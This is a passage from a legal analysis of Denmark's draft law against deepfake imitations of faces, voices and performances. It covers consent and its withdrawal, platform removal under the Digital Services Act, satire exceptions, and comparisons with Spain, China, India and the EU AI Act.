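Section 65a would protect performances, such as a singer's rendition of a song or a narrator's reading of a book. Denmark already protects recordings of these, but not against imitation. The draft also covers artists who do not perform a literary or artistic work, which could help acrobats and magicians, but it excludes purely athletic performances.

| | Everyone (section 73a) | Performers and artists (section 65a) |
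|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Appearance, voice, movements | A performance |
| Who has the right | Anyone, of any nationality | Citizens or residents of the European Economic Area |
| Duration | 50 years after the year of death | 50 years after the year of death |
| Money | Under general civil law | Reasonable payment for the use, plus damages |
| Court-ordered removal | Yes | Yes |
| Collective licensing | No | Yes |
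| Criminal penalty | None | None |

The European Economic Area consists of the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

The two rights can protect the same voice in different situations. If someone clones a Danish actor reading a novel, section 65a applies. If someone instead clones his voice for a fake television interview about his private life, the actor would have to use section 73a.

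The performers' right does not affect tribute bands, because they imitate an artist without digital means. The ministry is concerned about the growing number of songs on streaming services that copy a musician's voice, since these compete directly with the musician's own recordings.

### Consent, and taking it back

Under section 73a, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person imitated must give it through a statement or a clear action. Whoever shares the imitation must prove that they had consent, so victims do not have to prove that they never agreed.

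People could withdraw their consent at any time and in any form. Withdrawal would apply only to future publication, so earlier sharing would remain lawful. Suppose Maria lets a gym use a digital copy of her in its online advertisements, then changes her mind after three months. The gym would have done nothing wrong, but it could not publish new advertisements with the copy. The notes do not explain whether it would also have to take down the advertisements already online, which may be what Maria cares about most.

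If Maria consented as part of a contract, general contract law also applies. Withdrawing consent does not by itself end the contract, so she might have to return her fee or compensate the gym. Her position is still stronger than under NO FAKES, which gives people no right to leave a licence early.

However, a professional narrator may not be able to withdraw consent at any time. A cloned book reading falls under the performers' right, where consent follows existing copyright practice, and the notes do not repeat the right to withdraw. The people most likely to sell a licence to their voice would therefore have less freedom to change their minds than people who never perform.

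Like NO FAKES, the new rights would not affect contracts signed before the law takes effect, but would apply to contracts that the parties extend afterwards.

### How an imitation would come down

The ministry's main aim is to get platforms to remove imitations. It relies on the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets out how online services must handle illegal content but mostly leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal. Once the Danish law makes an imitation unlawful, removal would work roughly as follows:

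1. The person notifies the platform, explains why the imitation is illegal and says where to find it.
2. The platform assesses the notice. If it knows that the content is illegal and does not act quickly, it can lose its protection from liability.
3. If the platform removes the content, it has to give the uploader reasons, and the uploader can complain through the platform's own system without going to a notary.

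The 2025 political agreement published by Denmark's culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) adds that the Danish regulator and the European Commission can fine platforms that neglect these duties, for instance by not responding to notices. The ministry also warns that the new rules apply only in Denmark. A platform could hide a video from Danish users and leave it visible everywhere else, which might be enough for a Danish local politician but not for a singer with fans abroad.

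If a platform refuses, the person can go to court. A judge could order the removal or destruction of unlawful copies, and of materials and tools used mainly to make or use them illegally. A court might therefore be able to order the destruction of a cloning model built to imitate one singer and used mostly for unlawful songs, if it considered destruction proportionate. The power could hardly apply to a general model like Qwen3-TTS, which people mostly use lawfully.

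### Whether copyright is the right place

In October 2025 the Danish parliament's culture committee, Kulturudvalget (2025), asked the minister to answer criticism from Bernt Hugenholtz, a law professor who supports the idea but considers the legal framework wrong. The committee pointed to an apparent paradox in using copyright, which traditionally supports the sharing and use of creative work through licences and payment, to stop people from sharing imitations. American critics of NO FAKES raised a similar worry about click-wrap licences.

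The ministry replies in its notes to the draft that the general right is closely related to the performers' right, and that the Copyright Act already governs much of the material people use to make imitations. It also acknowledges that the general right is a personality right. The draft would rename the law the "Copyright etc. Act" to reflect that it contains more than copyright.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle notices about any illegal content, including an unlawful imitation, whether the ban is in a copyright act, a criminal code or a separate law on personality rights. Supporters also argue that copyright offers a familiar route to removal, but this is therefore a weak argument for the general right.

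The argument is better for performers. EU copyright law makes large sharing services directly responsible for protected works that users upload, and the draft extends this to imitations of performances. A service without a licence must make serious efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified, so a singer might not have to report every upload of the same fake song, an advantage that section 73a does not give ordinary people.

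The concern about tradable property also applies mainly to performers. Their right would follow the copyright rules on transfer, inheritance and collective licensing, in which an organisation can negotiate for many artists at once. The ministry kept the general right out of collective licensing because that right is closely tied to a person's identity. People could still consent to others using an imitation of them, as they could under an ordinary personality right.

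Existing personality law can also deal with voice cloning without relying on copyright. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to a German dubbing actor after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The actor relied on Germany's general personality right. A separate Danish law on likeness would therefore probably serve most people just as well, and the additional platform duties for performers could stay in the Copyright Act.

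### Satire that people might believe

Section 73a would not cover imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of society or of those in power. But even satire would need consent if it were misinformation that could specifically and seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, privacy, reputation or property. According to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the October bill also allows satire unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation.

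One example of dangerous misinformation in the ministry's notes is a caricature with a realistic imitation of a police chief encouraging vigilante justice. Another is a fake picture of a well-known person urging the public to make particular large financial transactions. Damage to someone's reputation counts only if it is especially serious, for instance if they could lose their job. It would not matter whether the person sharing the imitation knew it was dangerous misinformation.

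Courts would consider how obvious the joke is, how lifelike the imitation looks and whom it targets. Politicians have to tolerate more criticism than private people. The satire should be clear from the picture alone and from the sound alone, because many people watch videos on mute and others listen without watching.

Somebody animated Stampe's profile picture so that she seemed to speak, and she told Politiken that she found this very intrusive even if the word "satire" appeared at the end. Under the draft, a label at the end might not be enough, since many viewers would stop watching before they saw it. The same video with a clear label throughout would probably be lawful, however intrusive she found it.

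Justitia, a Danish rule-of-law think tank, objected that the limit on satire could make it unclear when satire and criticism of those in power are allowed, particularly because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". The Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) put this concern to the minister and also asked whether the government had documented any cases in which deepfakes had threatened democracy in Denmark.

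The government argues that the rule respects freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it covers only imitations that people could confuse with reality and makes large exceptions. That may be enough for a court, which can weigh the details, but Justitia's concern is justified because a platform has to decide first. Its reviewers would have to judge whether a video is mainly satire, whether it misinforms and whether it creates a specific danger. Removing the video is the safer choice for the platform, as it is under NO FAKES.

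Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. A satirist whose video is taken down a week before an election will benefit little from winning in court a year later. Parliament could make the rule more predictable by defining misinformation in the law, for example as a false factual claim that a reasonable viewer would believe.

A separate exception would let news organisations show an imitation that is already public if this is necessary to inform people about current events. A broadcaster could play part of a fake speech while reporting that it was fake, but could not use the clip merely to make an unrelated story more entertaining.

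### Spain keeps likeness with honour and privacy

Spain's bill of July 2026 would replace a 1982 law on honour, privacy and image. Control over a copied face or voice would remain one of the rights that protect a person's dignity, rather than come under copyright.

The draft that the Spanish cabinet approved in January 2026 would make it a violation of these rights to use someone's AI-generated image or voice without consent, for example in advertising. People could consent to the use of their image from the age of 16. Posting a photograph on a social network would not give others permission to use it elsewhere, which matters because many copies start from a public picture. The draft would also allow satire and fiction about public figures if the work clearly disclosed the use of AI. The July bill may differ in some details.

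Someone who wants a fake video removed would get much the same result under the Spanish or Danish approach, because the Digital Services Act applies in both countries. Spanish courts have the advantage of decades of rulings on how to balance a person's image against free expression. A Danish performer, however, would benefit from the stricter platform duties and payment rules that come with copyright.

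### A cloned narrator in China and a cloned singer in India

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, prohibits violating a person's right to their likeness by forging it with digital technology. It also applies the rules on likeness to voices, as far as they fit. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court used this provision in a case about a voice actor surnamed Yin.

Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave some of them to a software firm, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. Other companies resold the product, and Yin eventually heard her voice in videos she had never recorded.

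The court held that the actor's right covers a synthetic voice if the public can link it to her by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. Owning the copyright in her recordings did not entitle the media company to let others clone her voice. The court ordered the media company and the software firm to pay her 250,000 yuan, roughly $35,000. The companies that had only sold or used the product did not have to pay, because the court did not find them at fault.

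Separating the rights to a recording from the rights to the voice helps anyone who has sold recordings. Under this reasoning, a publisher needs separate permission to clone a narrator's voice, even if it owns every audiobook she has made. But Yin, like the actors who sued Lovo, had unusually good evidence, because she could trace the clone through a chain of contracts.

In India, the singer Arijit Singh sued in the Bombay High Court over AI tools that could make other people's speech or singing sound like his. In July 2024 the court granted him a temporary order, finding that offering tools that convert any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates their personality rights. Indian judges have developed these rights without a specific statute.

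The Indian order goes further than the Danish draft in one respect, because it covers the tool as well as the songs people share. But it was only an interim decision, and its reasoning relies heavily on Singh's fame, so a schoolteacher whose voice was cloned could not be confident of the same result. Under the Danish draft, she would not have to show that her voice had commercial value.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

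Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. A company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, although an amendment in July changed some of the Act's deadlines.

A visible label can warn viewers before they believe a fake advertisement, and a machine-readable mark can help a platform find synthetic videos among millions of uploads. The mark only helps if it survives editing and compression, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to remove it. Fraudsters will not comply with their duty to disclose deepfakes. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from that duty, so a student who makes a fake video of a classmate does not have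 to label it.

Labelling could also weaken claims under the Danish draft. If a company follows the AI Act and clearly marks a lifelike copy of an actress as artificial, viewers are less likely to confuse it with her, and section 73a may no longer apply. Denmark could avoid this by making recognisability the test instead of confusion, as the court in Beijing did.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that create pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent, according to Mladina's *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026). The European Commission announced that the ban on such "nudification" apps began to apply in December.

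The European ban targets the tool, so it can prevent some images from being made, whereas the removal duty in the American TAKE IT DOWN Act begins only when a victim reports an image. The ban should be most effective against apps that openly advertise undressing people, because regulators can easily identify them and app stores can stop offering them. It will do less about models people have already downloaded. Victims still need other laws to get an existing image removed or to claim compensation, and the ban does not cover a cloned voice in a fake interview or a swapped face in an ordinary advertisement.
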